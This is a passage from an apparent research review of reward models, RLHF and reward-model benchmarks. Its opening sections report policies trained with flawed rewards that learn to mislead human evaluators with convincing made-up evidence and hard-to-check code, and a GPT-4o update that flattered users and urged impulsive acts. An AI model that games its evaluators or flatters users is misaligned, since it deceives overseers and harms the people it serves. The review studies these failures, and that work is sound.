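Finding such mistakes requires questions with known answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In the first, a policy answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The team hired 35 freelancers, who could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second, the policy wrote Python programs. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and they could run it on their own tests.

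The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an answer came from the policy before or after training. They judged both policies on 250 questions per task.

For the question-answering task, Wen and colleagues trained policies with two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

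| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model from argument ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

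Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. An error rate of 58.5% on a two-option question is worse than chance. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and had not become careless. But three minutes is very little time to check an argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and an average reader would have to leave most of it unread.

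Training made errors in the answers harder to spot. Before training, the policy's arguments often started by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other. After training, they were more consistent, and the made-up evidence in them was more convincing. The policy's incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so the students had to rely on their own tests, and some of the wrong programs passed all of those tests.

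Validating the reward in advance would not have prevented this. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between evaluators, so by the usual standard it was a good substitute for human judgement. A policy trained directly on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flaws in the reward appear to be responsible, not reinforcement learning itself.

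Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined the code and argue that the setup was far from ordinary RLHF. Training cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens. When the critics had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. Training also cut short about 30% of the programming problems.

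The critics then repeated the training that used a general reward model, this time giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage. They also used a newer Llama model and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. A reward model learned from human preferences can therefore make answers more correct if it has the information needed to judge them.

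Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming policy. The original study's first author told them that the reward model's information was limited deliberately, because the human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. The original ratings still show that approval can rise without any gain in correctness. But they come from a policy that mostly had to guess, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how often this happens when a policy and its reward model are given the material they need.

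### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Raters can also reward agreement. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or sycophantic (telling people what they wanted to hear). This became a problem in ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

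OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company ran before releasing a new version of its model. Offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

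The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward signal. Both measured whether a reply pleased the user at the time, which flattery often does even if it leads to a bad decision a week later. A test of sycophancy has to measure something else, such as whether the model still corrects a user who is confidently wrong. User ratings remain useful for other purposes because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something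 went wrong. The company did not publish how much each change contributed, so the episode does not show that the ratings alone caused the problem.

### Biases in reward models with high benchmark scores

A reward model can also favour certain groups or values without its developers intending it. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 16 dedicated reward models and 11 policies trained with DPO. They studied five of these models in detail, which all scored between 83 and 95 on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

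One test uses StereoSet, a dataset in which each short context has one continuation that fits a social stereotype and another that contradicts it. The measure is the logarithm of the odds that the reward model scores the anti-stereotypical continuation higher, so zero means no overall tendency. The results for Skywork-Reward-8B, once the top-ranked model of its size on RewardBench, show why a single average can mislead.

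| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Log-odds | Anti-stereotypical continuation scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | +0.289 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | +0.416 | 60% |
| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 36% |
| All | 2,123 | −0.037 | 49% |

The overall figure is close to neutral only because opposite tendencies cancel out. The religion figure comes from too few pairs to rule out chance, but the gender result recurs across models. Twelve of the 16 dedicated reward models significantly favoured gender stereotypes, and none significantly favoured the reverse.

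Among the 24 reward models with published RewardBench scores, those with higher scores tended to be more accurate on tests of safety, moral norms and ethics (a rank correlation of 0.80) and better at avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). The correlation for avoiding gender stereotypes was −0.37, which was not statistically significant. The links for race and religion disappeared among reward models built from the same family of base language models, so they mostly reflect differences between families.

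Avoiding stereotypes can also lead a model to prefer irrelevant text. One of the five models, InternLM2-7B, scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. In best-of-n sampling, this preference could produce off-topic answers. But the result depended heavily on the prompt. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez explicitly asked for a continuation, the model strongly favoured the relevant sentence, as the other four did. The size of each of these biases is therefore uncertain, and the researchers did not train policies to see whether the biases carry over.

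In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated what a reward model inherits from its base model. They had ten leading reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score every token in their vocabularies as the answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used word lists from psychology to compare the scores of words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", with those of words about communion, such as "love" and "friends".

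Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The average ranks differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks were normally distributed, a random draw from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Neither "freedom" nor "love" is a wrong answer, but a developer who chooses a base model for its performance may also be choosing between such values without knowing it.

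To rule out differences in preference data, the team trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical pairs with identical settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training on about 77,000 pairs and then stayed roughly constant. In further experiments, countering the difference between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models that other researchers had trained from Llama and Gemma on more than 630,000 pairs also had a large gap between them, but the training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may preserve its values too.

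## How do reward model benchmarks work, and what do their scores show?

RewardBench, on which the biased reward models above scored well, is one of several benchmarks that test reward models directly. Each consists of prompts with two or more answers, usually with one labelled best. The score is usually the share of prompts on which the reward model ranks that answer highest. The benchmarks differ mainly in how close the answers are and in who or what chose the best one.

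### Strong answers against weak ones

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first general benchmark for reward models. It has four sections containing 2,985 preference pairs, most of them adapted from existing test sets. Chat (358 pairs) mostly compares an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model. Chat Hard (456) contains pairs whose answers are closer in quality, and trick pairs in which the rejected answer looks polished but responds to a slightly different prompt. In Safety (740), the reward model should prefer a refusal if the request is dangerous and a helpful reply if it only sounds dangerous. Reasoning (1,431) compares correct programs with buggy ones, and reference solutions to maths problems with a language model's incorrect attempts.

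The final score also includes a fifth section, Prior Sets, with test data from older preference datasets. It counts half as much as the others, partly because its labels are noisy. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the best open model in the paper, scored 89.0 overall but averaged 90.8 on the four main sections alone. Two RewardBench scores are therefore comparable only if both treat Prior Sets the same way.

Chat was easy from the start, with 18 of the 20 best open models in the paper getting more than 90% of its pairs right. On Chat Hard, the best score was 76.8%, and two of the 20 did worse than chance. One likely reason for the gap is that the two answers in a Chat pair usually come from different models, so a reward model can do well by recognising the stronger model's style. The maths pairs allow a similar shortcut, since people wrote the correct solutions and a language model wrote the incorrect ones.

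### Separating substance from style

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) removed this shortcut by having GPT-4o write both answers to most of their 1,327 prompts. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and kept one correct and one incorrect. For chat, they got GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own answers, and human annotators checked the results. In one pair, the answers differ only in whether Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition (correct) or entanglement (incorrect). One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47, but gave a longer version of the incorrect answer 4.66.

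The team then produced every answer in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with headings, lists and other formatting. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Normal" accuracy is measured on the three comparisons where both answers have the same style. In the "easy" comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the "hard" ones the incorrect answer does.

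| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 | 63.5 |

A reward model whose scores didn't depend on style would be about equally accurate in all three conditions. Skywork and Nemotron have nearly the same average accuracy, but between easy and hard comparisons Skywork's falls by 42 points and Nemotron's by 25. SOLAR has the opposite bias and scores plainer answers higher, so high accuracy on hard comparisons does not by itself prove that a reward model's scores are unaffected by style. On hard comparisons, Skywork was right only 28% of the time in maths and 31% in code, far below chance.

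The drop in scores from RewardBench to RM-Bench also shows how much easier RewardBench's pairs were. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM got 86.4% on RewardBench's reasoning section, but in RM-Bench it got only 63.2% on maths and 54.8% on code, averaged over all nine comparisons.

### Labels from a model, an answer key or a vote

Most of RM-Bench's labels are based on facts, tests or answer keys. Many real requests have no such standard, so *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 as the judge. Its roughly 3,200 prompts came mainly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and covered 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. Fourteen language models wrote the answers. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features of a good answer, then rated every answer against that list on a five-point scale. The researchers kept only pairs whose ratings differed by less than 2.5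 points, to avoid choices that were too obvious.

RMB contains more than 18,000 pairs of answers, as well as lists in which the reward model must rank one winner above at least two worse answers. *RM-R1* (2025), a paper on reward models that reason before judging, reports 25,845 test instances in the whole benchmark. The lists are much harder than the pairs. GPT-4o's accuracy on helpfulness fell from 81.5% on pairs to 63.9% on lists, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on harmlessness fell from 66.1% to 29.9%.

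GPT-4o had the highest overall score of the models tested. This may be partly because its judgements are similar to those of GPT-4, which labelled the pairs. Zhou and colleagues asked three people to judge a sample of 200 pairs, and these judges agreed with GPT-4's labels on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs.

*JudgeBench* (2024) relies on answer keys instead. It converts difficult existing datasets on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding into pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026), which uses the benchmark, counts 350 pairs written by models of the GPT-4 class and 270 by models of the Claude 3 class. Automated judges evaluate each pair in both orders, to reduce the effect of position. In 2024 GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance. *From LLM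 Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that reward models scored between 59% and 64%.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a pair of datasets, one built from human votes and one from answer keys. The first contains 16,038 votes that 6,120 people cast on Chatbot Arena between answers from 20 leading models. The prompts span more than 121 languages, and about 55% are in English. Frick and colleagues measure pairwise accuracy, excluding ties, and also whether a reward model ranks the 20 models in the same order as the voters did. The ranking test is easier because noise in single votes largely averages out.

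The second PPE dataset imitates best-of-n sampling. It has 2,555 prompts from five established tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (advanced science), MBPP-Plus (programming) and IFEval (instruction following). Each prompt comes with 32 answers from the same language model, and the original test's checker marks each answer right or wrong. With a few exceptions, Frick and colleagues dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right, because the reward model's choice hardly affects the result on those prompts.

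For each reward model, the team plots how often the model's top-scoring answer out of K is correct, for K from 1 to 32. A curve that rises and then falls is a sign of overoptimisation, because some of the extra answers score highly but are incorrect, so the team reports the curve's peak and end point separately. To include automated judges, which cannot easily compare 32 answers at once, the team also draws five pairs of answers per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

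Athene-RM-70B had the best average on these pairs, 69%, with 59% on the science questions. A baseline that judged answers by length alone averaged 46%, and only 31% on programming, where wrong answers tended to be longer. Claude 3.5 averaged 68% with one judging prompt and 59% with another, so an automated judge's score depends on both the model and the prompt. Wording can also affect the scores of ordinary reward models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez raised the accuracy of INF-ORM-70B, a leading reward model, from 42% to 69% on one ethics test by rewording the prompt that came before the answers.

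### RewardBench 2: new prompts and four answers

The earlier benchmarks take most of their prompts from public sources, so developers may have used those prompts in training. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 are real users' questions that the WildChat team had collected but not released. Malik and colleagues also checked the prompts against 20 widely used tests of language models and found no overlap. They collected answers from 20 different models to keep the comparison fair, because they had noticed that reward models slightly favour text written by the language model they were built from.

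In every domain except Ties, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest. For each of the six domains, the table lists the score of the model with the highest average (Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B) and the range of scores among the 21 top models in the paper.

| Domain | Prompts | What the right answer does | Top model | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
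| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | 84.6 | 67.4–87.2 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 35.0–66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the correct result | 77.6 | 61.7–89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as appropriate | 96.7 | 88.1–96.9 |
| Focus | 495 | Responds to the prompt and not to a similar one | 98.4 | 80.5–98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Is one of several equally valid answers | 81.2 | 67.2–90.6 |

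The top model averages 84.1. Precise instruction following is by far the weakest domain, with a median score of 45% among the 21 models. A model that solves tasks well does not necessarily judge them well in every domain. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest maths score, 89.8, but the lowest Focus score. The table includes no automated judges newer than 2025, so these figures do not show how models from late 2026 would perform.

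Malik and colleagues labelled answers differently in each domain. For instruction following, programs checked whether each answer obeyed the rule. All four answers to a prompt came from the same model, so that a well-written answer that broke the rule would not compete with a poor one that obeyed it. For maths, the team took the most common answer among strong models as correct and then verified every item by hand. For factuality, GPT-4o labelled answers accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of each set of four. The team discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed.

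Claude 3.7 Sonnet had therefore chosen the labelled answer for every factuality item that was kept, but it scores only 73.3% on factuality in the results table. The judging prompt was different and the model's output may vary between runs, but the gap suggests that verdicts on subtle factual errors are unstable even for a model that helped make the labels.

Ties has its own scoring rule. The prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a good reward model should score all of them above every wrong answer without strongly preferring one. Suppose a reward model scores the right answers from 2.0 to 3.0 and the best wrong answer at 1.5. It earns credit for accuracy because every right answer outscores every wrong one. It misses the rest of the credit because the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the best wrong one, 0.5, is smaller than the spread of 1.0 among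 the right answers. Training on these scores would push a policy towards a single colour more strongly than away from the best-scoring wrong answer.

### Why four answers lower the score

Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Part of the drop is simple arithmetic. Suppose a reward model has a 90% chance of ranking the right answer above any one wrong answer. If the three comparisons are independent, the chance that it gets all three right is

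0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73%. In practice the comparisons are not independent, because the same right answer takes part in all of them. If the reward model happens to overrate that answer, it wins all three comparisons at once. Suppose the three wrong answers are equally good and each score contains a separate, normally distributed error of the same size. A pairwise accuracy of 90% then gives about 78% with four answers.

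RewardBench scores from Ghazaryan and Dönmez allow a rough comparison with this arithmetic. The RewardBench 2 score for INF-ORM comes from Malik and colleagues, and the others come from *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026).

| Reward model | RewardBench | Expected with four answers, if independent | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.0 | 85.7 | 76.5 |
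| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 92.8 | 79.9 | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.5 | 74.1 | 66.5 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87.6 | 67.2 | 53.4 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.2 | 57.6 | 58.1 |

These five models lose 25 points on average. The format alone would account for 17 of those points if the comparisons were independent, or about half of the loss under the less extreme assumption that errors are normally distributed. The rest presumably comes from harder or unfamiliar material. The estimate is rough because Ties follows a different rule and because it uses a single average for sections that differ widely.

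The median score of 45% on precise instruction following is above the 25% expected from random guessing among four answers. If the comparisons are independent, 45% corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 77%.

### How far the benchmarks agree

Wang and colleagues compare about 20 reward models and judges on five benchmarks, counting PPE's two datasets as one. They took many of the scores from a 2025 paper and measured the rest themselves, so this selection is not a current leaderboard.

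| Reward model or judge | RewardBench 2 | PPE votes | PPE correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 76.7 | 64.2 | 63.2 | 72.2 | 65.8 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 65.9 | 57.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 66.5 | 60.6 | 61.4 | 67.7 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 73.1 | 59.8 |
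| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.7 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 74.5 | 64.8 |

The newest Skywork model leads on every benchmark in the table, which is better evidence of general improvement than a high score on a single benchmark. Nemotron and QRM have the same RewardBench 2 score, but QRM predicts human votes barely better than chance. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet score lower than most of the others on RewardBench 2, but only the Skywork model predicts human votes better than they do.

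The RMB column in the same comparison shows why copied scores need checking. Wang and colleagues label it pairwise accuracy, but GPT-4o's entry, 73.8, equals its overall average in the paper by Zhou and colleagues, and that average includes the harder lists. On pairs alone, GPT-4o scored about 81%. The new reward model that Wang and colleagues propose gets 78.0 in this column, and that figure does seem to cover only pairs, because the model scored between 61% and 66% on lists. Its apparent lead over GPT-4o on RMB probably comes from comparing two different measures.

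Malik and colleagues found much closer agreement when they ran 17 of their own reward models on several benchmarks. RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.96 with RM-Bench and 0.89 with the PPE votes. But the 17 include three very weak models, which scored 41, 22 and 6 on RewardBench 2 and did badly on almost every benchmark. Without them, the correlations calculated from the published scores fall to about 0.78 and 0.46. The benchmarks identify the same bad reward models but rank the good ones much less consistently. A later section covers whether any of these scores predicts the quality of a trained policy.

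### What can inflate a score

A reward model's benchmark score can be inflated if the model saw the test prompts during training. A model that would otherwise get 80% of items right scores 84% if it has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. RewardBench carries this risk because it reuses public prompts. Skywork, which develops open reward models, left 4,957 pairs out of version 0.2 of its preference data because they overlapped with RewardBench. This change made little difference to its models' scores on RewardBench 2, which uses new prompts. The score fell from 75.8 to 75.3 for the model with 27 billion parameters and from 73.1 to 71.8 for the one with 8 billion. The dropped pairs evidently added little general skill, but these results do not show how much they had raised scores on the original RewardBench.

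New prompts protect a benchmark only until its creators publish them. PPE's vote dataset has an advantage because Frick and colleagues can collect new votes on Arena with new prompts and newer models.

Developers can also tune to a benchmark without training on its prompts, by choosing the data and settings that raise its score. Malik and colleagues report that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agree less for other developers' reward models than for their own, which they had not tuned to the new version. They see this as a possible sign that developers had optimised for the old one. An unusually large drop in a model's score from one benchmark to the next may be due to such tuning, but the model may also be weak in the new domains.

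Wrong labels distort scores in a different way. Suppose a share e of the pairs have the wrong answer marked as chosen, and a reward model ranks a share a of all pairs correctly, regardless of how they are labelled. Its expected score is

score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If 10% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 90%, and one model's true 5-point lead over another shrinks to 4 points. A score above 90% would mean that a model had partly learned to reproduce the labelling mistakes.

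Zhou and colleagues' annotators also judged pairs from RewardBench, and agreed with its labels on 74.8% of helpfulness pairs and 89.1% of harmlessness pairs. The disagreements are not necessarily labelling errors, since annotators overlook mistakes and some pairs are designed to mislead. Still, a reward model that scores 95% matches the labels much more closely than these annotators did, so a lead of a few points at that level is weak evidence that one model judges better than another.

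Scores on the original RewardBench have little room left to rise. The best open model that Lambert and colleagues listed scored 89.0, and INF-ORM later reached 95.0. A benchmark is saturated when the best models make so few errors that the remaining ones no longer separate them. RewardBench 2 is nearly saturated in its Focus and Safety domains. Its top model fails on about 8 of the 495 Focus prompts and 15 of the 450 Safety prompts, but on 54 of the 160 instruction-following prompts. Most of the room for improvement is in the three smallest domains, where chance affects the score most.

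### Differences smaller than the sampling error

The top model's 66.3% on precise instruction following means 106 correct choices out of 160. A different sample of 160 similar prompts would have given a somewhat different result. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation:

standard error = √(0.6625 × 0.3375 / 160) ≈ 0.037

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 7.3 points, in each direction, so it runs from about 59% to 74%. Narrowing it to 2 points in each direction would take around 2,150 prompts.

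Gemini 2.5 Pro comes second in this domain with 61.9%, equivalent to seven fewer correct choices. Both models judged the same prompts, so the significance of this gap depends on how many prompts only one of them got right. A lead of seven would be statistically significant only if there were about ten or fewer such prompts. There were almost certainly more, because the two models are quite different and each failed on more than 50 prompts. The result therefore does not establish which is better at judging precise instructions.

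The overall average is more reliable, but less so than if all 1,865 prompts counted equally. It gives each domain equal weight, so one instruction-following prompt counts three times as much as one Focus prompt. If the Ties score varies like an ordinary percentage, the top model's average of 84.1 has a margin of about 2 points in each direction. The models in 8th to 15th place are within 1.4 points of each other (76.7 to 75.3), so their order may well be due to chance.

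The problem is worse on smaller benchmarks. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, which at an accuracy of around 60% gives a margin of error of 5 points in each direction. That margin is as wide as the range the review reports for reward models, 59% to 64%. RM-Bench makes nine comparisons per prompt, but these add less precision than nine independent comparisons would, because they all use versions of the same two answers. Its chat section has only 129 prompts.

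Reporting only the best of several models adds to the error. If a developer trains 20 equally good reward models and reports the highest score, that score will on average be almost two standard errors above the true value. On RewardBench 2, this could raise the average score by up to about 2 points, or somewhat less if the 20 models tend to fail on the same prompts. Testing the chosen model on a second benchmark that wasn't used to select it would avoid this bias.

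## Which changes to reward models have produced measured gains?

Developers have tried to improve reward models by changing the preference data, the initial language model, the stages of training and the form of the output. Cleaner data has produced the largest gains on benchmarks, but the evidence from trained policies is stronger for adding a stage of pretraining. Reward models that write out their reasoning do well on some benchmarks but take much more compute to run.

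Modifying the loss function has not always helped. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared several reward models derived from Google's Gemma 2 27B. Various developers had modified the loss function, but none of their models matched the average score of the original Skywork model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also found that 16 of the 20 best models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. They concluded that the data was limiting reward models' performance.

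### More data and better-checked data

Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. The first stage of checking ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. In each round, people labelled a small set of pairs and language models labelled a larger one. The team trained a reward model on the larger set, tested it on the human-labelled pairs, and looked for new pairs similar to the ones it found difficult. The number of new pairs, k, depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the human label:

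k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5; otherwise k = 8 · (1 − p), rounded up

The method added eight similar pairs for each pair that the reward model ranked wrongly, but only one for each pair that it ranked correctly with 90% confidence. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples.

The second stage involved no people. The team kept a pair only if its label agreed with a reward model trained solely on human-verified pairs, and with either the best first-stage reward model or the language models.

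The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, built on Llama 3.1, averages 85.8 over seven benchmarks. Its predecessor, built on the same Llama model and trained on about 80,000 pairs, averages 69.1. INF-ORM, the best earlier open model, has 70 billion parameters and averages 73.8. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 49.3% to 86.5%. Some of the public training data may overlap with older benchmarks, but the score also rose from 71.8 to 84.1 on RewardBench 2, which uses mostly unreleased prompts.

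The new model was trained on over 300 times as many pairs as its predecessor, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality. Experiments on an earlier, 16-million-pair version of the data test that effect more directly. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the team's starting reward model, whereas scores kept rising as the team added checked pairs. With only 290,000 checked pairs, the new model already scored higher than the best earlier open model.

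In the first round, filtering by people raised the average score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs improved their filtering by 0.9 points.

The annotators' instructions and tools also affected the gains. The team started from a reward model that averaged 71.0 and had the same annotators label three sets of pairs, each under different conditions. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels added 0.4 points. When they also had written guidance for each pair, the gain was 1.1 points. The full procedure, which required them to search the web for factual claims and run any code, produced a gain of 3.2 points. Reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so only the gain from the full procedure is clearly larger than the existing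 differences between sets.

Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels on pairs they had discarded and added those pairs to the training data. The average benchmark score rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the public labels had marked the worse answer as chosen. They also report strong results in RLHF, but they measured only benchmark scores in the experiments that isolate the effect of checking.

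### The starting model, its size and the length of training

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models under controlled conditions, varying the starting model, the data, the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the data). They used two preference datasets, the Tulu mix of about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o and the Skywork mix of 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The table gives the best RewardBench 2 score for each combination they report.

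| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | – | – | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Tulu 3 70B SFT | 66.2 | – | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1 |

The choice of starting model mattered more than its size. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 3.3 points for Llama Instruct and 4.0 for Tulu SFT. Starting from Llama 8B Instruct instead of Llama 8B Base, the same model before instruction training, added 7.9. The Tulu models, which also descend from Llama 8B Base, scored between the two. Skills from earlier training seem to carry over to the reward model. On the maths section, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, a model known for its strength in maths, beat even the 70-billion-parameter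 Llama.

The smaller Skywork mix gave a higher average than the Tulu mix for every starting model tested on both. With Tulu 3 8B SFT, the Skywork mix gave a higher score on Focus (93.7 against 71.3) but a lower one on factuality (62.9 against 74.3). Combining the mixes raised the average further in every case. The gain was largest for Qwen, at 8.8 points over the better single mix, but about 5 of those points came from the small Ties section.

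Each score is the best from several settings and random seeds, and Malik and colleagues tried more settings on some starting models than on others. They ran most of their early searches on Tulu 3 8B SFT and trained the 70-billion-parameter models only with the most promising settings. The benefit of size may therefore be somewhat larger than the table shows.

Developers usually train reward models for a single epoch to avoid overfitting. Of the 18 models that performed best for their combination of starting model and data, eight had trained for two epochs. This shows that a second epoch need not hurt, but measuring how much it helps would require pairs of runs that differ only in the number of epochs.

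The Skywork-Reward-V2 models all learned from the same 26 million pairs, so comparing them also shows the effect of size and starting model. Those built on Alibaba's Qwen3 average 70.9 with 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2 with 1.7 billion, 77.8 with 4 billion and 79.3 with 8 billion. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 version averages 6.5 points more than the Qwen3 version of the same size. Better data can also make up for a large difference in size. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averages more than INF-ORM, which is about 40 times larger.

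All these scores come from benchmarks. In the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues described earlier, the nine policies trained with sound reward models scored within 1.2 points of each other, so a gain of a few points on RewardBench 2 may make no measurable difference to the policy.

### Pretraining a reward model to tell policies apart

Preference labels are scarce compared with the text used to pretrain language models. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes POLAR, a way to pretrain reward models without human labels. It trains a reward model to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model.

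For each prompt, the team takes two answers, a₁ and a₂, from one model and a third, b, from another. The reward model scores a pair of answers by how likely they are to share a source, and training minimises

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a₁, a₂) − r(a₁, b)))))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with "same source" in place of "preferred". In the equation behind DPO, an answer's reward depends on how much more likely the answer is under the best policy than under the starting one. A model that estimates how typical an answer is of a desired policy therefore provides much of the information needed to calculate a reward.

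Pretraining does not teach the reward model which policy people want, so in a second stage people rank three answers to the same prompt. The reward model learns to score the second-best answer higher than the worst for closeness to the best. To train a policy, developers must supply a reference answer to each prompt, written by a person or a strong language model. The reward model gives the policy a higher score when its answer is closer to the reference.

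Dou and colleagues tested how well POLAR predicts preferences, using prompts from RMB. They gave the model the top-ranked answer as a reference and asked it to choose between the second and third. The 7-billion-parameter version scored an average of 5.8 points higher than WorldPM, a reward model ten times its size. The headline gains are much larger, such as from 54.8% to 81.0% on science and technology questions, but they come from the categories where POLAR did best. The team tested the other reward models with and without the reference in the prompt and reported the better result.

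They then used PPO to train four policies with each reward model and tested the policies on 20 benchmarks. The table shows the average scores.

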